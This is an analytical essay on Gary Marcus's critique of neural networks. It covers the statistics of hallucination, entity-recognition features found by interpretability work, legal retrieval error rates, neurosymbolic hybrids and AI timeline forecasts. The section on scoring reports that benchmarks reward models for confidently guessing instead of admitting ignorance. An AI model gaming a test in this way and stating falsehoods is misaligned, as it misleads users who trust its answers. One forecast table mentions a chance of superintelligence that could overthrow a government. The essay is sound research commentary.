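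Blending is a plausible explanation for the Shearer error, since the correct fact is all over the web. But Marcus inferred it by looking at the output, and with enough imagination, almost any mistake can be traced to something similar. Blending doesn't explain the bass player's name well, because the biography gave it as David Stanhill, which matches nobody Marcus or Shearer knows. Models can also keep individuals separate within a text, as the binding IDs for Alice and Bob show, so if they lack records of individuals, they lack them for what they learned in training.

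### Birthdays that nobody could learn

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Spelling has patterns, so a model that has read enough can tell that "Greatings" is wrong. Birthdays have no pattern, and someone who knows a million of them is no better at guessing the next. Kalai and colleagues turn this observation into a proof by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and sorting statements into true and false. A model that hardly ever produced a falsehood would have to give true statements higher probabilities than false ones, and anyone could then use those probabilities to sort them. Where sorting is impossible, some falsehoods are therefore unavoidable. For a base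 model, one that has only learned to imitate text, the result is roughly:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

Half the statements in the sorting test are true and half are false, so guessing gets 50% wrong, and the formula then gives a rate near 100%. The full formula subtracts two corrections. The first is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The second is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things occur in the text.

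To estimate how many birthdays are unlearnable, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 of the first 100 fish caught in a lake are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next fish belongs to a new species is about 20%. Suppose a training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of them are for people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of further statements would then be about people whose birthday the text never gave. The model has learned that a date comes next, so it supplies one, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate on birthdays is therefore about 20%. The model may still get the birthdays that appeared once right, since they are used only to estimate how many others the text left out.

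Marcus agrees that even perfect data would leave some errors, because the process that lets models generalize also makes them hallucinate. He concludes that AI needs a different structure, in which facts are "first-class citizens". But the proof does not depend on a network's design. A system with a separate record for every person would have the same error rate if it were trained to imitate the same text, because its records would not include birthdays it had never read. The records would help only if the system declined to answer when a birthday was missing.

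Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But it would be terrible at imitating human writing, which is what a base model is trained to do.

The theory's definition of a fact can be odd. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under the version Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper instead assumes that someone has already divided all plausible statements into valid ones and errors.

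### Why guessing pays

After the first stage of training, companies train models further, partly to make them admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the tests used to compare models work against this. Nine of the ten popular tests they checked gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing on those nine.

Suppose that two models know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30. One admits its ignorance. The other guesses, and gets six more right and 24 wrong. Their scores depend on the penalty for a wrong answer:

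| Penalty for each wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 |
| 1 point | 70 | 52 |
| 9 points | 70 | −140 |

Without a penalty, the model that makes 24 false statements ranks above the one that makes none. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how confident a model must be before it answers. If this threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

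p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to use this rule because they doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination could outweigh all the others.

The calculation proves that guessing raises a model's expected score, but not that models guess for this reason. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and afterwards they matched less closely. This is some evidence that the later training favoured confident answers, though the change could have other causes. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model under the two scoring rules and compare how often each makes things up.

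### A signal for unfamiliar names

A scoring rule can teach a model to admit ignorance only if something inside the model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a signal. The researchers asked small models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features, to look for features that separated the two groups.

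In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a "known" feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and an "unknown" feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both features worked for all four kinds of name. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, the model refused far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

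The researchers found these features in the version of Gemma that had not yet had chat training. Training only to imitate text had therefore produced a signal that distinguishes known names from unknown ones, and later training seems to have put that signal to use. The "unknown" feature works partly by weakening the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name.

Anthropic's researchers report a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in Transformer Circuits Thread. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude said it had no definite record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it named a sport apparently at random, once choosing chess.

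The same mechanism can misfire even when researchers don't intervene. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he had not written. The "known answer" features were weakly active, evidently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude had declined without intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

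These experiments count against Marcus's view that models have no measure of their own confidence, but the Karpathy case supports a version of his argument about records. A database search for Karpathy's papers returns either a title or nothing, so the same search that retrieves a fact also shows whether the database contains it. In Claude, one mechanism signals that the name is familiar and others produce the title, and the first can be active even when the others can't produce a title reliably.

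The evidence has limits. The researchers studied a model that is now old, and they had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects. In one case, activating the "unknown name" features did not stop Claude from answering a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

### Looking up the law

If missing records cause hallucinations, access to good records should reduce them. A common way to provide that access is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for material relevant to a question and gives the model both the question and the material. Looking things up works best when the answer is an entry in a reference work. Marcus thinks this is why IBM's Watson won at Jeopardy!, a quiz show in which, as he recalls, about 99% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia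 pages.

Legal research is a harder and more useful test, because courts expect every cited case to exist. *Hallucination-Free?* quotes one seller of legal AI tools that described retrieval as "eliminating" hallucinations and another that guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations. To test these claims, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions, fixed in advance, to the leading tools. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), Lexis+ AI hallucinated 17% of the time and Westlaw's tool 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the university's own summary, adds that Ask Practical Law AI was also wrong more than 17% of the time.

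The products with access to documents therefore made between about a quarter and three fifths fewer errors than GPT-4. It is hard to say how much of this reduction came from the documents, because the products also differ from GPT-4 in other ways. Error rates also depend on the questions asked. In an earlier Stanford study, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69% and Llama 2 88%. GPT-4's scores in the two studies differ by 15 points, almost as much as the scores of the two commercial products.

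Some errors arise because the program finds the wrong documents. Foley & Lardner's *Stanford Researchers Analyze Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools* explains that legal questions often have no clear-cut answer and that the relevant sources vary with time and place. A search might return a real case on the right subject but from the wrong state.

Models also make mistakes even when they have the right document, because they don't always stick to it. Marcus cites a test with 60 questions about CNN articles, in which the models received the articles and still hallucinated between 15% and 60% of the time. These errors can't be due to rare facts or a lack of access to the facts.

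Newer models have long replaced all the ones behind these results, though LLRX still relied on the legal figures in February 2026. In his conversation with Greene that spring, Marcus mentioned a more recent result, in which Claude was "92% honest", and took this to mean an 8% error rate. He didn't name the test, and honesty differs from accuracy because an honest answer can still be wrong. Even an 8% error rate would be far too high for a lawyer who files briefs without checking the citations.

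### What databases get wrong

Marcus is right that a database doesn't invent a nationality for Harry Shearer. But if someone has entered "British" by mistake, the database will return "British" every time, and a program that reasons from the entry may draw more false conclusions even if its logic is valid. A network trained on thousands of pages about Shearer can in principle get his nationality right despite one bad source, though the biography shows that this doesn't always happen.

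Gaps in the database are a more common problem. The hallucination-free system that Kalai and colleagues describe would answer "I don't know" to nearly every question. At one minute per fact, entering 20 facts about each of a million people by hand would take one person about 170 years of full-time work, and some of the facts would be out of date before the end. Marcus concedes that symbolic systems have "never been very good at learning". A language model could fill in the database automatically, but it would also enter its hallucinations.

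Using a database also requires matching the question to the right record. If a text mentions a Gary with a connection to Henrietta, a database with separate entries for Gary Marcus and Gary Oswalt doesn't settle which one the text means. That requires interpreting the text, which language models are good at. Marcus recommends combining the two approaches for such reasons, but he told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that this would not be enough to build systems that can observe something and work out a structured representation of it for themselves.

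### Separating the explanations

The statistical explanation works best for obscure facts. It explains why models invent birthdays and predicts roughly how often a base model should do so, and the argument about scoring helps explain why later training doesn't eliminate these errors. The statistical explanation is weaker for the mistake about Shearer's nationality, because the correct answer appears many times in the training text, and Kalai and colleagues say that large models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong. Blending of similar individuals is a better explanation for that mistake, but it is unclear which system made it. Marcus first attributed the biography to Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, and a year later thought it came from ChatGPT. If it was AI Overviews, the system had probably retrieved pages about Shearer, and the fault may lie in how it used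 them.

Neither rarity nor missing records explains every false answer. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes the letters hard to count. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, spells the word out and correctly answers one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a "poor model". Their theory could class blending as the same kind of error, so the two explanations don't strictly exclude each other. The practical question is which cause produces more errors.

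An experiment could separate them by training networks from scratch on biographies of invented people. The researchers would vary how often each fact appears and, independently, how unusual it is. Suppose that 90% of the voice actors in this world are British and 10% American. For an American who never appears in the training text, both explanations predict the answer "British", since it is the best guess. The other cases are more informative:

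| Test | If rarity and guessing are the main causes | If missing records are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| American voice actor mentioned 1,000 times | Almost always "American" | Sometimes "British" |
| Same actor, in a world where most voice actors are American | No change | Fewer errors |
| Training that penalizes wrong answers | Most errors become "I don't know" | Errors about familiar people remain |
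| Same facts supplied as sentences or as database records | Little difference | Records work much better |

The last test bears most directly on the critics' remedy. The legal studies compared systems that had documents with one that had none, so they could not show whether providing knowledge as records makes a difference. To find out, researchers would have to give one model the same facts as documents and as records, then compare its errors at the same rate of "I don't know", because a system can make fewer mistakes by answering less often.

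## Did deep learning research move towards what its critics asked for?

Marcus's remedy for hallucination, explicit records, belongs to a four-part programme for AI that he published in 2020. He now says that companies have carried out the first part. Leading systems run code and use proof checkers, much as critics recommended. But companies also kept improving the word-predicting networks that Marcus had called a poor use of researchers' time, and those networks learned much of what he thought engineers would have to add.

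### A week on Twitter

Marcus and LeCun debated politely in 2017. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus dates the end of their good relations to 2 January 2018, when he published his ten limits of deep learning. That November they argued on Twitter for about a week over what general intelligence would require. The Next Web reprinted the main posts. LeCun wrote that something was obviously missing, since deep learning existed and general intelligence did not, and that the interesting question was what. He claimed only that deep learning would be "part of the solution". Marcus could accept that because he wanted to supplement deep learning rather than replace it.

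LeCun and Marcus differed over how much the term "deep learning" covers. LeCun defined it as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", which includes almost any system that learns by small adjustments to its weights. A network that learned to bind variables would qualify. LeCun could therefore accept most of the abilities Marcus thought were missing, as long as training produced them.

Marcus offered to eat his hat, or make a large donation to charity, if someone showed him a deep network that could "invent math and astronomy". In 2026, Claude found the core of a 3-SAT algorithm without human input. This would meet the mathematical half of the challenge if "invent" means discovering something new, but not if it means founding mathematics as a subject.

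Laboratories were already combining machine learning with conventional programming. LeCun mentioned that Facebook's program for the video game StarCraft was largely rule-based, with a little machine learning. In October 2019, OpenAI presented a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. A neural network controlled the fingers, but a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, Marcus pointed out that deep learning had not computed the solution, and others replied that the robot could have learned to compute it with more training. Marcus later counted 13 uses of the word "neural" in OpenAI's paper and none of "hybrid" or "symbolic".

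### Bengio and Marcus in Montreal

Marcus debated Bengio in Montreal on 23 December 2019. According to gigasquid (2020), in *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, Bengio argued that deep learning could reach general AI within its own paradigm, while Marcus argued that deep learning also needed symbols and ideas from other disciplines. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reports that they found common ground on building hybrids of deep learning and other methods, but disagreed about terminology and the history of the field.

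The argument over what counts as deep learning continued over the holidays. The organisers' page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, lists five replies between 26 December and 1 January, including one by Marcus subtitled "The Deep Learning Pivot" and a definition of deep learning by Bengio. In the debate, Bengio had talked about networks that pass variables by name, a standard technique in some older programming languages. Marcus would call such a network a hybrid because it has variables, and Bengio could call it deep learning because it learned to use them, so each could claim its success for his own side.

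Two months later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus proposed a better test, which was to look inside a successful network and see whether its parts correspond to variables, bindings and operations. He wrote that the network would be a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation if they do, and a defeat for symbol manipulation if none do. By this standard, the binding IDs and abstraction heads that researchers have since found are a partial victory for both. The test shows what a successful system needs, but not whether engineers had to build it in.

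Marcus also hosted two later, much larger debates. In the first, in December 2020, he moderated three panels with 16 participants, according to Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020). He said that the question was no longer whether big data and deep learning were enough, but how to take AI to the next level. The second, on 23 December 2022, was about general intelligence, according to Stevenson's *City academic participates in the Montreal.AI debate* (2023).

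By 2022, some prominent deep learning researchers had moved closer to Marcus's position. Marcus notes that Andrew Ng and Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented a widely used type of recurrent network, expressed support for hybrids that year. LeCun also published a plan in 2022 for an AI with six built-in modules, one of them hard-wired to measure the system's "discomfort". Like Marcus, he wanted common sense, reasoning and better models of the world, but he wanted the system to learn as much of this as possible. Hinton had not changed his view, and said in November 2020 that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything".

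### Bengio's System 2

Twelve days before the Montreal debate, Bengio had presented his own plan at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. He thought deep learning was good at what psychologists call "System 1" thinking, which is fast and automatic, such as recognising a face, but needed to learn "System 2" thinking, which is slow and deliberate, such as planning a journey. Critics had been asking for networks that could handle compositionality, causal structure and data unlike their training data, and according to TechTalks' *The case for hybrid artificial intelligence* (2020), Bengio wanted the same.

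He expected networks to discover the necessary structure themselves. One method he was developing looks for causes by measuring how quickly a network adapts when its data change. Altitude affects temperature, for example, but not the reverse. Suppose a network has trained on data from lowland weather stations and then receives data from the mountains. If it predicts temperature from altitude, its rule still works, and it only has to learn that the new stations are higher. If it predicts altitude from temperature, it also has to revise the rule. A network that predicts effect from cause therefore adapts faster, and training can reward that. Another method encourages a network to divide into modules without anyone specifying what each module should do.

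Marcus liked both ideas but doubted that they would be enough. He later wrote that System 2 looked suspiciously like an attempt to implement the reasoning and abstraction that he and others had wanted symbols for. Bengio shared that goal, but after the debate he bet that variants of deep learning could achieve "symbolic-like computation" on a very different basis from classical AI. He expected them to have roughly human limits, such as coping with only a few levels of recursion, but also to learn, handle uncertainty and avoid the enormous searches that had slowed classical programs.

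Bengio's bet has held up better than the specific designs he proposed. Reasoning models work through problems in deliberate steps, which they learned to do through further training. But as far as anyone outside the companies that build them knows, they are fairly ordinary transformers that write out their steps as text and don't depend on special modules or a training method designed to find causes.

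### Four steps towards robust AI

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus set a more modest goal than general intelligence. He wanted "robust" AI that could apply its knowledge as flexibly and reliably as an ordinary adult. He argued that this required a hybrid architecture, large stores of abstract knowledge, ways to reason with that knowledge, and models of particular situations.

In April 2026, Marcus wrote that the first part had come to pass and that the other three would follow. That count is reasonable if it concerns the methods he recommended. It is too low if it concerns what AI systems can do:

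| Part of the programme | Do leading systems have the ability? | Did they get it the way Marcus proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid architecture | Yes, many can run code or call other software | Largely |
| Abstract knowledge | Yes, though they still make things up | No, except in mathematics |
| Reasoning | Yes, especially where answers can be checked | Partly |
| Models of situations | Yes, but not reliably | Mostly not |

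The largest attempt to give a machine abstract knowledge was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. People spent thousands of person-years writing common-sense facts for it in a precise logical form. Marcus conceded that most people who had heard of Cyc thought it a failure, but he still wanted databases of general truths, such as that liquid will probably escape from a broken bottle. He wanted machines to learn most of these truths but to start with frameworks for time, space and causality. GPT-2, which had no such database, completed one sentence about a broken bottle of water to read that the water "will probably roll".

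Current language models rarely make mistakes like that, but they learned about bottles from text and store the knowledge in their weights. Researchers still work on explicit knowledge. *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar about combining deep learning with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. The closest match to what Marcus wanted is the library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. It is large, abstract and exact, and AI systems build on it when they write formal proofs. Mathematics suits this approach because its definitions have no exceptions, whereas the rule about liquids fails if the bottle is in a sealed bag.

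Marcus's best example of machine reasoning was also from Cyc. Given a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, it could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters knew and intended at each moment, using, for example, the fact that a dead person does not have to marry anyone. But people had first translated the summary into logic by hand. Marcus wrote that a system that could do the translation itself and reason as well as Cyc would be a major breakthrough. Today's language models can read the summary, list what each character knows at each point and answer questions about it. They can also turn many such lists into code or logic, though they make mistakes. The breakthrough therefore came largely from the kind of system Marcus thought was heading in the wrong direction.

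The fourth part concerns what psychologists call a cognitive model, a record of a particular situation that someone updates as they learn more. Marcus imagines a child left alone at noon with a cookie in a closed jar. At 12:05 the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. An observer infers that the child opened the jar, took out the cookie, ate it and closed the jar, and that the last two steps could have happened in either order. Marcus saw no sign of cognitive models in Meena, a chatbot that Google had trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2. Meena named Avenged Sevenfold as its favourite band, then its least favourite, then its favourite again. He wrote that expecting cognitive models to emerge from ever more text was "like waiting for a miracle".

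Something like the cognitive models Marcus asked for has since emerged. GPT-6 Astra's notes on where the player is and what it is carrying are a simple cognitive model, and nobody gave Astra the notation. Feng and Steinhardt found that even an early model from Meta kept track internally of who lived where. These records still fall short of Marcus's standard, which was reliability. They are less dependable than a database, and reasoning models lose their place in long puzzles. But he was wrong that progress on this problem would require a different kind of research.

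### Is a model with tools a hybrid?

Marcus bases his claim that the first part has come true on systems that combine a language model with conventional software. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) traces this to 2023, when OpenAI let its models write Python code and have a separate program run it. He contrasts this with Hinton's 2018 remark that recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Chollet, who is not a longtime member of either camp, agrees that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, and says the same of AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero.

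Giving models tools has clear practical benefits. When Marcus asked ChatGPT to fill a small crossword grid without code, it gave one column as "REACT" when the letters spelled "RCRCT". OpenAI's o3 wrote a program and quickly produced correct grids. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, tools considerably raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Marcus saw evidence in the chart of these scores that further training brought diminishing returns, though he admitted that its horizontal axis had no clear units. Tools can include web search, which supplies facts rather than logic, so a higher score with tools is not always due to symbol manipulation.

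Marcus has since made much larger claims. In May 2026, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in Claude Code and called its success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001" (Marcus, 2026). But the number of lines is weak evidence of what they contribute, because much of the code in any large product displays text, opens files or handles permissions. Neural networks themselves run on conventional software, as Marcus points out. If any symbolic code were enough to make a system a hybrid, even GPT-2 would be one, so the term is informative only if the symbolic part does some of the reasoning.

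Who worked out the method also matters. People wrote Kociemba's algorithm and OpenAI installed it, so that robot fits Marcus's description well. With the crossword, o3 wrote the program itself, and the interpreter only ran it. A sceptic of the hybrid label could compare o3 to an accountant who works faster and more accurately with a spreadsheet, and argue that using one doesn't mean the accountant lacks the concept of addition. Critics can reply that they never cared where a system's symbols came from, and that the accountant makes mistakes without the spreadsheet.

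Both readings have some truth, but they apply to different parts of present systems:

- **Written-out reasoning:** This is mainly a learned skill, since conventional software only passes the text along.
- **Code execution:** This is a real division of labour, since the interpreter guarantees that the computer follows the network's method exactly.
- **Tree search:** This is the clearest case of an added component. People wrote AlphaGo's search, and Marcus notes that the networks alone play less well.
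- **Proof checkers:** Lean supplies certainty, and the network supplies most of the ideas.

Symbolic software also has a less visible role in training. Marcus suspects that most modern models learn partly from data that symbolic programs generated, and says that the Chinese company DeepSeek has acknowledged this. Companies also train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward the model when it is right. This role in training supports the critics better than the size of Claude Code does, because without such programs the networks might not have learned to reason so well. But once trained, the network can use the skill without the checker.

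The critics' own definitions add to the confusion. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls the field a "broad church". The AI researcher Ashok Goel finds the usual labels misleading and says the symbolic school is really committed to knowledge, and to using it to reason and to learn from modest amounts of data. By that standard, research has moved much less towards the critics, because a Python interpreter contains no knowledge of bottles or cookies and the models that call it still learn from trillions of words.

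Hybrids with more built-in structure can be far more efficient on narrow tasks. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a planning system by Timothy Duggan and colleagues that used nearly 100 times less energy than the purely neural system it was compared with. But they designed it for one purpose, and Marcus says a general system would have to work out for itself what structure each problem needs. Nobody has built one by combining hand-made parts. The computer scientist William Regli told Scientific American that such a design would be a "two-headed beast".

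### Scale and better algorithms

Marcus argues that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, "not because of scaling". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also gives scale a secondary role, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

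Outside estimates also indicate that methods have improved quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that reaching a given level of capability takes about one-sixth as much training computation each year as the year before, so after three years the same result would need about 1/216 as much.

Kaplan's figures also separate the two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict text, and its average error is called the loss. In the second, reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the losses, along with scores on Anthropic's index of capability:

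| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of these at predicting text, but the reasoning models o1 and o3 were more capable. GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, yet their scores differ by more than 15 points. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also predicted text nearly equally well, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Better text prediction therefore cannot explain these gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reaches a compatible conclusion from other data, finding that the best models' scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

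This counts against the view that larger networks and more text would be enough, and Marcus deserves credit for doubting it. But "algorithmic progress" covers every improvement that doesn't come from using more computation, and most of the known examples have nothing to do with symbols. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits much of the progress to the replacement of older recurrent networks with transformers in 2017 and 2018. Another example is the 2022 correction of a rule Kaplan had helped devise for dividing computation between a larger network and more training text. Reinforcement learning is also a general method, and Marcus wrote in 2022 that it would not be enough on its own.

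The transformer is the only item on that list that critics might cite as a move towards what they asked for, because attention works a little like a computer's memory. But its designers did not give it variables or rules, and Li and Webb's small networks learned an abstract pattern without attention.

Pretraining has also improved, and tools cannot explain the improvement. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's record of how well 13 of its models predict the company's own code. The loss, which measures prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A network in this test only predicts text, so it cannot run a program or look anything up. The record doesn't show whether larger networks or better methods caused the change, and better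 prediction does not always make a model more capable, as GPT-4.5 showed.

To show that symbolic machinery caused a gain, researchers would have to train two systems with the same data and computation, build the machinery into only one, and compare them on a wide range of tasks. Kaplan's comparison of models over time cannot show this. Comparing one finished model with and without Python cannot either, because it measures how useful the tool is to a network that has already learned to program.

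## What does the critique imply for AI timelines and safety?

Nobody has yet run that comparison, so forecasters and governments have to rely on weaker evidence to judge what current systems lack. The critique does not provide enough support for two inferences that some people draw: that general intelligence is far off because networks lack symbols, and that AI is not very dangerous yet because general intelligence is far off. Marcus himself rejects the second inference.

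### From missing symbols to a late arrival

Spelled out, the argument for long timelines is:

1. General intelligence requires reliable symbol manipulation.
2. Present neural networks lack it.
3. Further training will not supply it.
4. A hybrid system that has it will take a long time to build.
5. General intelligence is therefore far off.

The critique itself covers only the first two steps. In 2022 Marcus put the chance that general intelligence will need symbol manipulation at 80%. Suppose someone accepts that figure and agrees that networks lack the ability today. They give a 50% chance that training will fail to supply it and, if it does fail, a 50% chance that a hybrid will be slow to build. The whole argument then has a 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, chance of holding. General intelligence could still be far off for other reasons.

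The claim about training is hard to defend in its strong form, because networks have learned to bind variables in simple tasks. The remaining claim is about reliability. Marcus (2026) writes in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that language models are often spectacularly right but sometimes "bafflingly wrong", and that this is as true now as when ChatGPT came out in 2022. His observation describes the kind of error, but a forecast also depends on whether errors are becoming rarer.

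Marcus's recent claims of vindication also weaken the case that a hybrid will take long to build. If a language model that runs Python is the hybrid he had in mind, companies already sell it. He can reply that general intelligence needs a more ambitious hybrid, with explicit knowledge and reliable models of situations, and that nobody knows how to build one.

Even an ambitious hybrid might arrive sooner than the past pace of research suggests, because AI now helps with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. A hybrid that would have taken 20 years at the old pace would take 10 at double the pace, and about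 7 to 15 across METR's range.

This estimate is shaky. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even if AI speeds up work on improving language models, it might not speed up the invention of a different kind of system.

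### How fast are the tasks getting longer?

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is 6.2 doublings above 27 hours. If the trend continued, models would reach it in about 22 months, in autumn 2028.

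The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current growth rate, an error of that size would shift the date of a milestone by only about four months.

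Equal multiples in time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked, but this does not explain away the more recent gains, which are on longer tasks.

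Even forecasts a few months ahead have been hard to get right. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from five to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours makes the original guess look about right, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

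The best evidence for longer timelines comes from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two measures of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay each milestone by only about a year and a half, because 33 is about five doublings. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

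Models also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Marcus had predicted this pattern for GPT-6 Astra, but it has an explanation that does not involve symbols. A computer can check a program much more easily than a choice of research direction, so reinforcement learning helps more with programming. The weakness still matters for timelines, because inventing a new kind of hybrid requires choosing research directions well.

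### What the forecasters disagree about

Forecasts differ widely even among people who follow the same evidence. These are four from November 2026, all given on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center | One chance in three of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down |
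| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | More than a 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | About a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

Erdil's forecast is the closest to what critics might expect, but it has a different basis. In the discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil says that the main disagreement is over a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research enough to speed up progress enormously, even with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to give it more than a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Someone could agree with this and still believe that neural networks can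 learn to manipulate symbols.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, grants that current systems have some of the limits critics describe, such as needing too much data, but expects these limits to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI can do AI research by itself. This challenges the argument from missing symbols, because a real gap has little effect on timelines if automated researchers can soon close it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also says that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, yet still expects superintelligence by 2030.

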